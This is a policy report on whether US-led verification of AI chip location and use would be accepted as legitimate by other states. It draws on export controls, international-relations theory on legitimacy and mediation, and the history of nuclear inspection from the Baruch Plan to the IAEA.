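# Trust and legitimacy of AI compute verification led by one dominant power

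## What AI compute verification is and who can run it

AI compute verification means checking claims about where AI chips are, who uses them and for what. "Compute" here means the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. If governments ever agree to limit the most powerful AI systems, for instance by capping the computation used to train one, each will want to know whether the others are complying, and checking the hardware is an obvious way to find out.

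No international agreement to verify AI compute exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. The system now operating is narrower and run by one country. The United States tries to make sure that the AI chips it allows companies to sell abroad stay with permitted buyers in permitted places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, is in charge of this.

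The US government has the most practice in checking AI chips, and US companies own most of them. This raises a question of legitimacy. A verifier, meaning whoever collects and judges the evidence, is legitimate when the states it checks believe it has the right to check and judge them, which is different from having the power to compel them. Whether other states would grant that right to a verifier under US control depends partly on politics and partly on technical matters, such as what a check exposes and who keeps the results.

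### Why chips are easier to check than software

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Developers wire thousands of these chips together in a data centre.

Software is hard to inspect because anyone with access to a trained model can copy it to another country without going through customs. Ansari lists three properties that make compute different. It is detectable, because training needs buildings that draw a lot of power. Governments can exclude people from it by controlling sales. It can also be measured, because the number of operations a chip performs roughly indicates what its owner can build.

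Outsiders can already count AI chips fairly well. The research group Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Locating the chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, while its survey of data centres, which targeted only the largest sites, accounted for 15% of them. Satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones start to look like other buildings.

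AI compute verification is practical because few firms are involved in making AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. All three companies are American and rely on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%. That market includes phone chips and much else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors. They also count only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) and one maker of the machines that print the finest circuits (ASML in the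 Netherlands).

Ownership is also lopsided. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. In a separate Epoch AI dataset that sorts large clusters by location, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance in May 2025 and China had 15%.

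If the United States led verification, a handful of friendly governments could monitor nearly all new production of AI chips. But exempting American data centres would leave most of the world's compute unchecked, and relying on American chip designers would miss Huawei, which in 2025 overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power.

### Four ways to check, and what each gives away

Location verification estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to reply. A server at a known place, called the landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The chip's greatest possible distance from the server is half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed, which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000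 km away.

If that server is in Singapore, a 1,000 km circle around it includes both Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so the check cannot show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia. It can rule out China, because even Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 km away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a second server narrows the possible location. If one in Bangkok also gets its reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, which excludes both Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta.

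A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply proves very little, because a dishonest operator can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that private high-speed fibre can make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet delays. The verifier can avoid this error by assuming the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, but then has to accept a circle of 1,500 km in the example above. Precision also depends on how many servers are nearby. In the tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the method located one chip to within 79 km in a region with many servers, but another only to within 298 km where the nearest usable server was farther away. An honest operator in a badly connected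 country would therefore find it harder to prove where its chips are.

A verifier who gets regular replies from every chip can combine them to learn roughly how much compute the host state (the country whose chips are being checked) has in each region, and when clusters start up or go offline. The replies don't reveal the data on the chips or, usually, a street address, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. Engineers can limit what the verifier learns. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines a secure device that would measure its own distance from the landmark and report only that it is inside a permitted area.

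All of this relies on cryptographic attestation, which proves a chip's identity. Without it, a small computer beside the landmark server could reply in place of a chip on another continent. The manufacturer places a unique secret key in each chip, and the verifier checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's records. The signed reply can also include a digital fingerprint of the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it), which lets the verifier detect alterations.

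Attestation is mostly harmless on its own, but each key corresponds to one physical chip, so anyone who can match keys to sales records can follow a chip from reseller to reseller. An intelligence service could use a list of firmware versions to find machines that lack the latest security fixes. The larger difficulty for a wary host state may be that it has to trust the manufacturer to vouch for the keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tries to avoid relying on these keys by identifying a chip from tiny timing differences across its surface, but its method offers weaker guarantees and requires the host to cooperate.

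A chip's location and identity don't show what it is doing or for whom. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A verifier therefore also needs records of workloads. Cloud companies already keep some for billing, covering the type of chip, hours of use, power draw and network traffic. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator who is disguising the work. Meters on the chip itself would be harder to fool, but they would need between 18 months and four years of development and then about four more years to spread widely enough. For now, verifiers have to get workload records from the companies that run the data centres.

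These records reveal far more than a location does. Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and other uses. Workload records would show that division, as well as when a developer begins a large training run. In a data centre that also serves a ministry or an army, they would show how much computing the state buys and when it uses the most.

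On-site inspection is the oldest and most intrusive method. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company sends its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will act as guides in advance. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and take photographs stamped with the time and place. They should also switch the machines on to detect dummies. A 2026 American indictment accuses three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of stocking a site with dummy servers, with copied serial-number stickers, after shipping the real ones to China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes checking building designs for hidden rooms. Inspectors who do this work properly will inevitably see the site's security measures, where its power comes in and what other equipment is there.

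Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a cheaper substitute for visiting the owner. The verifier picks a chip at random and gives its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to an approved address, which in their version is a US embassy, consulate or commercial office.

### Who can run the checks

Some verification methods need the host state's permission and some do not. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten methods on roughly this basis. Any state with satellites, spies or customs data can look for large data centres without permission, but inspectors need the host state to admit them. Location tracking and on-chip reporting need rules about the hardware, and therefore the manufacturers' cooperation. When most of the leading chip designers answer to one government, that government can order these features into chips before any host state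 has a say. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported chips to support location checks.

Arrangements for running the checks fall into three broad types, which differ in their answers to five questions. In the table, "lead state" means the single powerful country that designs, runs or controls a verification arrangement.

| Question | Unilateral | Bilateral | Multilateral |
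|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The lead state, in its own law | Two states, by negotiation | Many states, by treaty |
| Who collects the evidence? | The lead state's officials, or companies under its orders | Each state, from the other | An international body |
| Who holds the data? | The lead state and its companies | Both states, on agreed terms | The international body, under rules its members set |
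| Who judges? | The lead state | Each state judges the other, perhaps with a joint commission for disputes | The international body or its members |
| Who is exempt? | The lead state | Neither party | No member, unless the treaty says so |

Custody of the data covers who has the raw measurements, rather than just a summary or a verdict, and who may look at them. Reciprocity means that the verifier accepts the same checks it imposes on others, rather than being exempt.

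Real arrangements can combine features from different columns. If an international inspectorate depended on one member's satellite pictures, many states would judge the evidence but only one would collect it, and a state that distrusted the collector would have reason to doubt the verdict. Adding private companies does not necessarily change an arrangement's type. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal is unilateral on all five questions, even though exporters and independent auditors would do much of the checking because BIS is short of money and staff. BIS would accredit the auditors, run the database that stores their inspection results and decide what counts as a violation. The checks would not cover chips that never leave the United States, since those need no export licence.

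### An agreement is not an export control

The same verification tools can serve an international agreement or one country's export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten separate an agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. Export-control monitoring can use the same mechanisms with entirely different rules and a different institution. Under an agreement, a host state has accepted a limit, normally because other states accept it too, and in return the checks give it assurance that those states are complying. An export control is the supplier country's own law, used here to keep advanced chips from particular countries, above all China. It also applies to people who never agreed to it. Foreign resellers of American chips are liable under US rules, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", and BIS can fine them on its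 own authority.

The purpose of an export control can change with the government that imposed it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only as long as Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that it might not always want to. A host state that lets the equipment in has no treaty binding the supplier to its original aim.

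Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to try out methods that might later support international agreements. This is plausible for the engineering, but it is much less clear that the political lessons would carry over to such agreements, and governments' reactions so far are hard to interpret. A government that refuses American location checks on its Nvidia chips may resent the export restriction they enforce, may not want the United States to have the data, or may oppose anyone monitoring its data centres, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Acceptance is no easier to interpret, because a government that badly wants the chips will accept checks it considers illegitimate. Export controls also contain no reciprocal offer from Washington, so no government has yet reacted to one.

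A government's stated reasons for objecting are more useful than the objection itself because they suggest whether a treaty would resolve it. A government that fears location firmware contains a backdoor would presumably have the same fear under a treaty that used the same firmware from the same company. A complaint about who holds the data would apply only if the data still went to an American agency or firm. A complaint that the United States is withholding chips would no longer apply under an agreement that let every member buy them.

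## Why the power of the verifier affects acceptance

A government that refuses American monitoring of its chips may let someone else monitor them. It may expect the United States to judge it unfairly, or worry about what else American inspectors would learn and what power they would gain over its data centres. Most governments would worry less if the verifier were Switzerland. Political scientists have studied each of these fears, mostly in mediation, arms control and finance. They have also studied the more general question of why states obey international rules when no world government can make them.

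### Fear, advantage and a sense of right

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, the political scientist Ian Hurd (1999) gives three reasons why a state might obey a rule: it fears punishment (coercion), it benefits from obeying (self-interest), or it believes that the rule is legitimate and that it ought to obey (legitimacy). He expects most real cases to mix these reasons.

Any of the three can persuade a state to let inspectors in, but they lead to different kinds of cooperation. A state that complies out of fear will stop when the enforcer stops watching, so the enforcer has to spend heavily on surveillance. Coercion also causes resentment, which makes willing compliance less likely next time. This is a particular problem for a verifier. Inspectors in a state that cooperates only under threat have to search everywhere for hidden chips as well as count the declared ones,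 and they can't expect much help resolving discrepancies in the records.

Self-interest can be hard to separate from coercion. By Hurd's definitions, coercion leaves a state worse off than it was before, while a self-interested state picks the best option available, even if someone else has restricted its options by force. A country that accepts location checks in return for Nvidia chips fits both descriptions, because it is better off than it would be without the chips but worse off than when it could buy them freely. Either way, it will cooperate only as long as it benefits from the deal. If Huawei offered comparable chips without checks, the country would have little reason to accept checks on American ones.

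A state that considers the verifier legitimate treats compliance as normal and needs a special reason to refuse. This belief can come from the content of the rules, from the procedure that produced them or from their source. It takes longer to establish than fear does, but it is easier to maintain. Hurd also accepts that legitimacy can grow out of coercion, since many governments that people now accept were first imposed by force. States could therefore come to accept a monitoring system that Washington imposed, although Hurd gives no reason to think this happens automatically.

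### What would give a verifier the right to judge

Hurd is interested only in whether states believe an institution is legitimate. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask when that belief is justified. They had in mind multilateral bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Buchanan and Keohane require the continuing consent of democratic states and apply three standards. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. Its actions must roughly match its stated procedures and goals, which they call integrity. An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these standards it meets.

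A verifier with allies would find it hard to meet the standard of integrity. Buchanan and Keohane cite a finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A verifier that pursued smuggled chips in rival countries but overlooked them in friendly ones would also lack integrity, even if all its accusations were true.

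The standard of comparative benefit is easier for a lead state to meet. Buchanan and Keohane would tolerate a flawed institution if the alternatives were worse and it was able and willing to improve. On that view, American-led verification has its strongest claim to legitimacy while no international verifier exists, and that claim weakens once states could create one without undue difficulty or expense.

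Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these standards, because insiders control the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat persistent secrecy as grounds for presuming an institution illegitimate. They compare such an institution to a used-car dealer who won't let the buyer's mechanic look at the car. They also ask who the institution answers to. The World Bank was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors rather than to the people its rules affected. BIS has a similar problem, because it answers to the US president and Congress, whom voters in Malaysia or Brazil can't remove.

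However, openness is difficult for any verifier because the host state wants to keep its workload records private and the lead state wants to protect its intelligence sources. A verifier could publish its procedures and past error rates without publishing the data, but a sceptic would still have to trust the measurements.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people" to distinguish input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that express the preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve those people's common problems, with safeguards such as independent courts to prevent abuse. A verifier would have input legitimacy if the states it checks helped to write its rules,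 and output legitimacy if it caught cheats and could not misuse its access.

The two kinds of legitimacy can conflict for a verifier much as they do for a government, though the comparison is loose because Scharpf was writing about democracies and many states do not represent their citizens. Requiring everyone's consent is the fairest way to decide, but it can prevent any decision. An inspectorate in which every member had a veto might never accuse anyone. Majority voting avoids this, but Scharpf argues that it depends on a shared identity, which gives the minority reason to trust the majority to consider its welfare. It is hard to imagine China or the United States trusting the other's allies that much.

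He also points out that a decision can be fully democratic in one country and still harm people in another who had no say in it. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates affected French unemployment. An American rule that determines whether an Indonesian data centre gets its chips has the same defect, even if Congress properly authorised it.

Legitimacy also changes over time. *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations* (Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn, 2019) defines it as an audience's belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately. An organisation's procedures and performance influence this belief, and so do supporters' public efforts to justify the organisation and opponents' efforts to discredit it. Different audiences can disagree about whether the same organisation is legitimate.

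Every accusation a verifier makes is likely to start an argument about the verifier, because the accused government has a reason to attack the inspectors' motives whether or not it is guilty. The attack is more likely to work if the verifier is a powerful state with a record of using inspection access for other purposes.

### Why a partisan accusation persuades less

The simplest reason to distrust a lead state is that it might accuse its rivals falsely, or accuse only its rivals. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects how far its accusations can be trusted. Suppose that 100 host states have signed an agreement and 20 of them are cheating. A neutral verifier accuses 80% of the cheats and 5% of the innocent states. A partisan verifier, hostile to the states it checks, accuses 90% of the cheats and 40% of the innocent states.

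| | Neutral verifier | Partisan verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats accused, out of 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Innocent states accused, out of 80 | 4 | 32 |
| Chance that an accused state is cheating | 16 of 20, or 80% | 18 of 50, or 36% |
| Chance that a cleared state is cheating | 4 of 80, or 5% | 2 of 50, or 4% |

The partisan verifier catches more cheats, but a state it accuses is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. To make its accusations as convincing as the neutral verifier's, it would have to cut its false accusation rate from 40% to below 6%. Its clearances, however, are at least as informative as the neutral verifier's, because the chance of cheating falls to 4% when it finds nothing wrong.

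Partisan accusations also leave governments divided. If an ally of the lead state initially puts the chance of cheating at 50% and a friend of the accused puts it at 5%, an accusation from the neutral verifier raises these estimates to 94% and 46%. The partisan verifier's accusation raises them to only 69% and 11%, so the ally would probably support sanctions and the friend would probably consider the accusation a smear.

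A partisan verifier also hurts the lead state, because it gives other states less reason to comply. Under the neutral verifier, cheating raises a state's chance of being accused from 5% to 80%, a difference of 75 percentage points. Under the partisan one, the difference is only 50 points, because honest states already face a 40% chance of accusation.

Favouritism towards allies makes a clearance less informative. If an ally had a 20% chance of cheating, and the lead state accused 30% of allies that cheated and 1% of those that did not, an ally it cleared would still have a 15% chance of cheating. Rivals would learn little from the clearance and would have less reason to limit their own AI programmes in return.

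*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) examines the same problem in mediation, modeling a mediator who tells one side in a dispute how determined the other side is to fight. The mediator gives up nothing by speaking, so the listener has to ask whether the mediator would say the same thing if it were false.

In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri didn't believe it. The warning was true, but the United States leaned towards Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 Russian officials warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin then persuaded him to back down over Kosovo. Russia was on Serbia's side and had no reason to exaggerate the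 threat.

This suggests that a verification verdict is most convincing when it goes against the verifier's interests. If the United States reported that a Chinese data centre was within the agreed limits, other countries could believe it for the same reason that Milošević believed the Russians.

Kydd also finds that even a neutral mediator may not be believed. A mediator who cares only about preventing war will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not it is true. An international inspectorate could have a similar problem. If its staff cared most about preserving the agreement, they would have a motive to overlook a violation that might end it, and a suspicious government would discount their findings of compliance.

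Kydd also explains why good mediators are hard to find. Haig could judge Britain's intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but that experience probably also biased him in their favour. Knowledge and bias may be just as hard to separate in compute verification, since the governments that gather the most intelligence on a country's chips are likely to be its rivals.

This theory only partly applies to compute verification. Kydd's mediators offer only their word, whereas a verifier can show other governments serial numbers, photographs and signed replies from chips. The more of this evidence outsiders can check for themselves, the less the verifier's motives matter. Kydd also expects that mediators would be more honest if later events exposed their lies and they lost future work as a result. That could deter a verifier from falsely claiming to have found a hidden cluster,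 because others could go and look. Later events are less likely to expose a false claim that no hidden cluster exists.

Later research complicates the case for biased mediators. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) finds that when a mediator has to build trust between two parties, rather than warn one about the other, it is ineffective if it favours one side or wants only cooperation. Mediators who succeed have a stake in the issue but moderate views about it. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues found evidence for the original argument about bias, but also that governments seem more willing to use impartial mediators, who succeed less often. Verification may involve the same trade-off, with host states admitting neutral inspectors more readily even though clearance by a rival would be more informative to other countries.

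### What else the inspectors learn

A verifier can report honestly and still do harm with what it learns. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Sometimes the least information that would reassure the other side is more than the monitored state can safely reveal, and the two fail to agree even though an agreement would save both money. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War (where UN inspectors later faced accusations of spying), in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

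Compute verification seems prone to the same problem, because the workload records that would most reassure other states are also the most revealing. The danger of sharing them depends on who receives them. A country with long-range missiles and a large cyber force could use a map of a data centre's power supply to plan an attack, but most countries couldn't. The risk to commercial secrets also depends on who learns them. Early notice that a Chinese developer has started a large training run would be valuable to American AI companies, while a government with no AI industry would have no domestic company to pass it to. A powerful verifier therefore has to ask for less information than a weak one would, or offer more in return.

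A powerful state's own intelligence offsets this to some extent. If its satellites already show where the large data centres are, it can request less information from inspectors, and a visit to one of those sites reveals less that is new. But the host state doesn't know what the lead state has already found out, and may reasonably assume that inspectors would fill whatever gaps remain.

Moving the checks to an international body helps only if the information stays there. Inspectors on loan from the lead state could pass it to their government, and analysts who depend on the lead state's software might reveal it without meaning to.

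Unlike the fear of being caught, the fear of espionage applies as much to honest host states as to cheats, so refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. As an illustration, if a state had a 20% chance of cheating, and 90% of cheats but only 5% of innocent states refused inspection, a refusal would raise that chance to 82%. If fear of espionage led half the innocent states to refuse, a refusal would raise it to only 31%.

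### Control over chips after the sale

The lead state may also gain the means to cut other countries off. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) observe that global networks such as finance and the internet run through a few central hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to exercise it, can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their cases is SWIFT, the payment-messaging network whose records the United States used to track terrorist financing.

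The American companies that design most AI chips are hubs of this kind, and the US government can already order them to stop future sales. Suppliers have much less control over a chip after delivery, but verification could change that. A simple location check only reports where the chip is. But if engineers designed the chip to stop working without regular approval from a server, whoever controlled the server could shut down a foreign data centre years after the sale. China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 concerned both tracking and remote shutdown.

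A host state can fear that the lead state will switch off its chips even if the lead state has done nothing to suggest it would. The host state can believe that the current American government would never do this and still refuse to give the next one the option. Promises are unlikely to help much, because the host state is worried about what the lead state is able to do. It would need proof that the lead state can't switch off the chips, or a supplier in another country.

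Reducing one of the three fears can make another worse. Sharing raw evidence with many governments makes false accusations easier to expose, but it also spreads the host state's secrets. Designing chips to report only a yes or a no protects those secrets but leaves outsiders with less evidence to check. Neither measure reduces the fear of a remote shutdown.

### The case for a powerful leader

A powerful state may be the only one willing to carry out verification. If verification prevented a dangerous race to build more powerful AI, every country would benefit, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Inspectors, laboratories and satellites are expensive, but a very large state may gain enough from preventing the race to pay for them by itself.

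A powerful leader can also back its accusations with penalties. The neutral verifier in the example is right about four accusations in five, but its accusations won't deter anyone if nobody acts on them. The United States could respond to a violation by withholding chips or restricting access to its financial system. In Scharpf's terms, a lead state that reliably catches and punishes cheats could gain output legitimacy even though other countries had little say in its rules.

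In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), David Lake argues that states often accept a more powerful state's authority over certain matters in return for security and order. Part of his evidence is that countries in such a relationship with the United States spend less on their own defence. If he is right, a country under American protection might accept American chip monitoring as it accepts American military bases, and consider it legitimate.

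This is a good argument for why some American allies might accept monitoring. It is much less convincing for China, which gets no protection from the United States and would be the main target of the checks. Lake's bargain also requires the dominant state to restrain itself, because others accept its authority only if they expect it not to abuse it. The United States would weaken that expectation by exempting its own data centres. It also hasn't yet shown that it will pay for verification on this scale, and BIS is already short of money and staff for its current work.

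The United States could fund an international inspectorate without controlling it, by having one vote among many. Buchanan and Keohane's example of the World Bank suggests why this might be difficult, since the countries that paid the most also had the most influence. The United States might refuse to pay without similar influence, and other governments would then have to choose between an American verifier and none.

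### Telling distrust from cheating and bargaining

Governments rarely admit that they want to cheat or get a better deal. They are more likely to talk about sovereignty or espionage, and a government that sincerely fears espionage will say the same things. Hurd discusses five ways to find out why states obey a rule, and considers all of them imperfect. Researchers can measure how often states comply, but this doesn't explain why they do. They can study the reasons leaders give for complying or the excuses they give for breaking a rule, although both may be insincere. They can see whether other powerful actors defend an institution when it is under threat. They can also work out how states would behave under each motive and rule out the motives that don't fit what states actually do.

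This last method seems the most promising for verification, because one part of an arrangement can change while the rest stays the same. Suppose the lead state offered a reluctant government an alternative verifier that the lead state did not control. The alternative would have to be just as good at finding violations, because a government that planned to cheat would accept an incompetent one. The table shows how a government with each motive would be expected to respond.

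| Observation | The government distrusts the verifier | It wants to cheat | It wants a better deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone offers an equally capable verifier outside the lead state's control | It accepts | It finds a new objection | It asks for something in return |
| The lead state agrees to the same checks | It becomes more willing, if unequal treatment was the problem | It still resists | It may accept, or ask for more |
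| The lead state offers more chips but keeps the same verifier | It still refuses | It takes the chips and obstructs the checks | It accepts |
| The government's earlier conduct | It made similar objections to other powers' monitoring | It hid sites or bought chips through front companies | It raised the objection when negotiations began |

Similar comparisons can separate distrust of the United States from distrust of export controls and of verification in general. If a government rejects American checks on restricted chips but accepts the same checks when it can buy as many chips as it likes, it mainly objects to the restriction. If it accepts the checks only from another verifier, it objects to the United States as the verifier. If it rejects every version, it either objects to any monitoring or has something to hide, and its willingness to let inspectors into other sensitive industries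 would help to show which.

None of these tests is conclusive. Governments often have several motives at once, and a large enough offer might persuade even a state with sincere fears. States that cheat can also imitate honest ones. In Kydd's model, a side with something to hide accepts an unfriendly mediator if everyone would treat refusal as an admission of weakness. If governments treated refusing an inspection as an admission of guilt, cheats would have a similar reason to let inspectors in and hide the evidence, so acceptance would prove little.

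Historical evidence can be just as ambiguous. In a later book on the UN Security Council, Hurd attributed the end of sanctions on Libya to the legitimacy of Libya's arguments against them. Wong, reviewing the book, was not convinced, because sanctions tend to weaken with time anyway. The same doubt would arise if governments gradually stopped cooperating with American chip checks. They might have decided that the United States had no right to run the checks, or just grown tired of the paperwork. To tell which, it would help to know whether they had also let other inspections lapse, including ones run by bodies they trust.

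## Nuclear inspection: from American to international control

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union refused. Most governments have since accepted nuclear inspectors, who were often Americans at first and later international officials, but some still object to the terms.

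### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would manage or own every activity that could lead to a bomb, including the plants that made bomb material, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors and some power production under licence. The Authority would inspect these and survey the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch argued that this would make cheating easier to recognise, because any dangerous plant the Authority wasn't running would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

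Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Baruch promised that it would then stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but he left the timing to the treaty. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would give up its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

Baruch also wanted to remove the veto, which let any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block punishment of a violator, including itself. Baruch said there was no time for vetoes. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its territory might need 12 months or less. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought the argument over the veto was pointless because, if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to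 respond as they liked, even by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) agree in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal to ban atomic weapons first, destroy all existing ones within three months, and leave supervision to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In July he rejected the American plan outright. The Otago Daily Times (1946) reported his argument that national sovereignty was a cornerstone of the United Nations and that weakening it would endanger the whole organisation. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

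Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) describes another objection, that the new body would decide by majority vote and the United States had the majority. The Commission's vote on the plan that December supports this, since ten of its twelve members voted in favor and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained.

Wallace identified probably the most serious problem, the order of the steps. He said that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The plan required a survey of Soviet resources at the start, when the United States would still have its bombs, factories and bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have collected the information and then abandoned the process with little harm to itself.

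Stalin may not have refused for these reasons, though they were good ones. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory in general.

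Soviet diplomacy on inspection also looks tactical. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, telegraphed the Secretary of State that Gromyko's proposal was designed to obscure the real issue of inspection. In July Gromyko told the Commission's control committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. One of his scientific advisers warned in October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies in November, after Molotov told him that the Americans were exploiting this weakness. The bodies were to sit within the Security Council system, where the veto applied.

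Nobody offered Stalin both an equally capable inspectorate outside American control and an American promise to disarm on the same timetable, so his motives were never tested. The evidence suggests that he would have found another objection, but his distrust and his desire for a bomb partly overlapped. Gromyko also said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", and a government that expects its rival to keep the bomb has a reason to want its own.

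Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. American reluctance was one of them. Many officials in Washington expected the monopoly to last for years, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. A fairer plan would have deprived Moscow of its best public arguments, but it probably wouldn't have changed its answer.

### From American inspectors to international ones

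In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest arrangement. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology and accept checks that they were not using it for weapons. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957 but had no inspection system for its first few years. Meanwhile, the United States exported reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements. Buyers promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and gave American officials the right to check.

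The obligations were mostly one-sided. In 1955 Canada promised to use American nuclear supplies only for peaceful purposes, while the United States remained free to use Canadian supplies for weapons. The Canadians didn't see this as an insult, because they regarded the American arsenal as part of their own defence. This resembles the bargain David Lake describes, in which states accept another state's authority in return for protection.

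American officials wanted the IAEA to take over the inspections. They had spent years trying to agree on common rules with other Western exporters, so that a buyer couldn't escape the checks by changing supplier. The IAEA's first procedures, adopted in January 1961, gave them a common standard. But every country with a bilateral agreement except Japan at first objected strenuously, according to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Fischer, who had helped to negotiate the agency's statute and worked there for more than twenty years, explains that the buyers were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile state. In the IAEA Bulletin (1997), he recalled that many governments thought the idea of admitting unknown foreigners to their most advanced laboratories "little short of outrageous".

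So some states may prefer an American verifier to an international one. In AI verification, an American ally might rather show its data centres to Americans than to an international team with Chinese or Russian members.

The buyers gave in partly because they had little choice. The Kennedy administration debated whether to coerce them and generally preferred persuasion, but many of the agreements were due for amendment and the buyers still depended on American supplies. Fischer says this gave Washington enough leverage to get them to agree, "however reluctantly".

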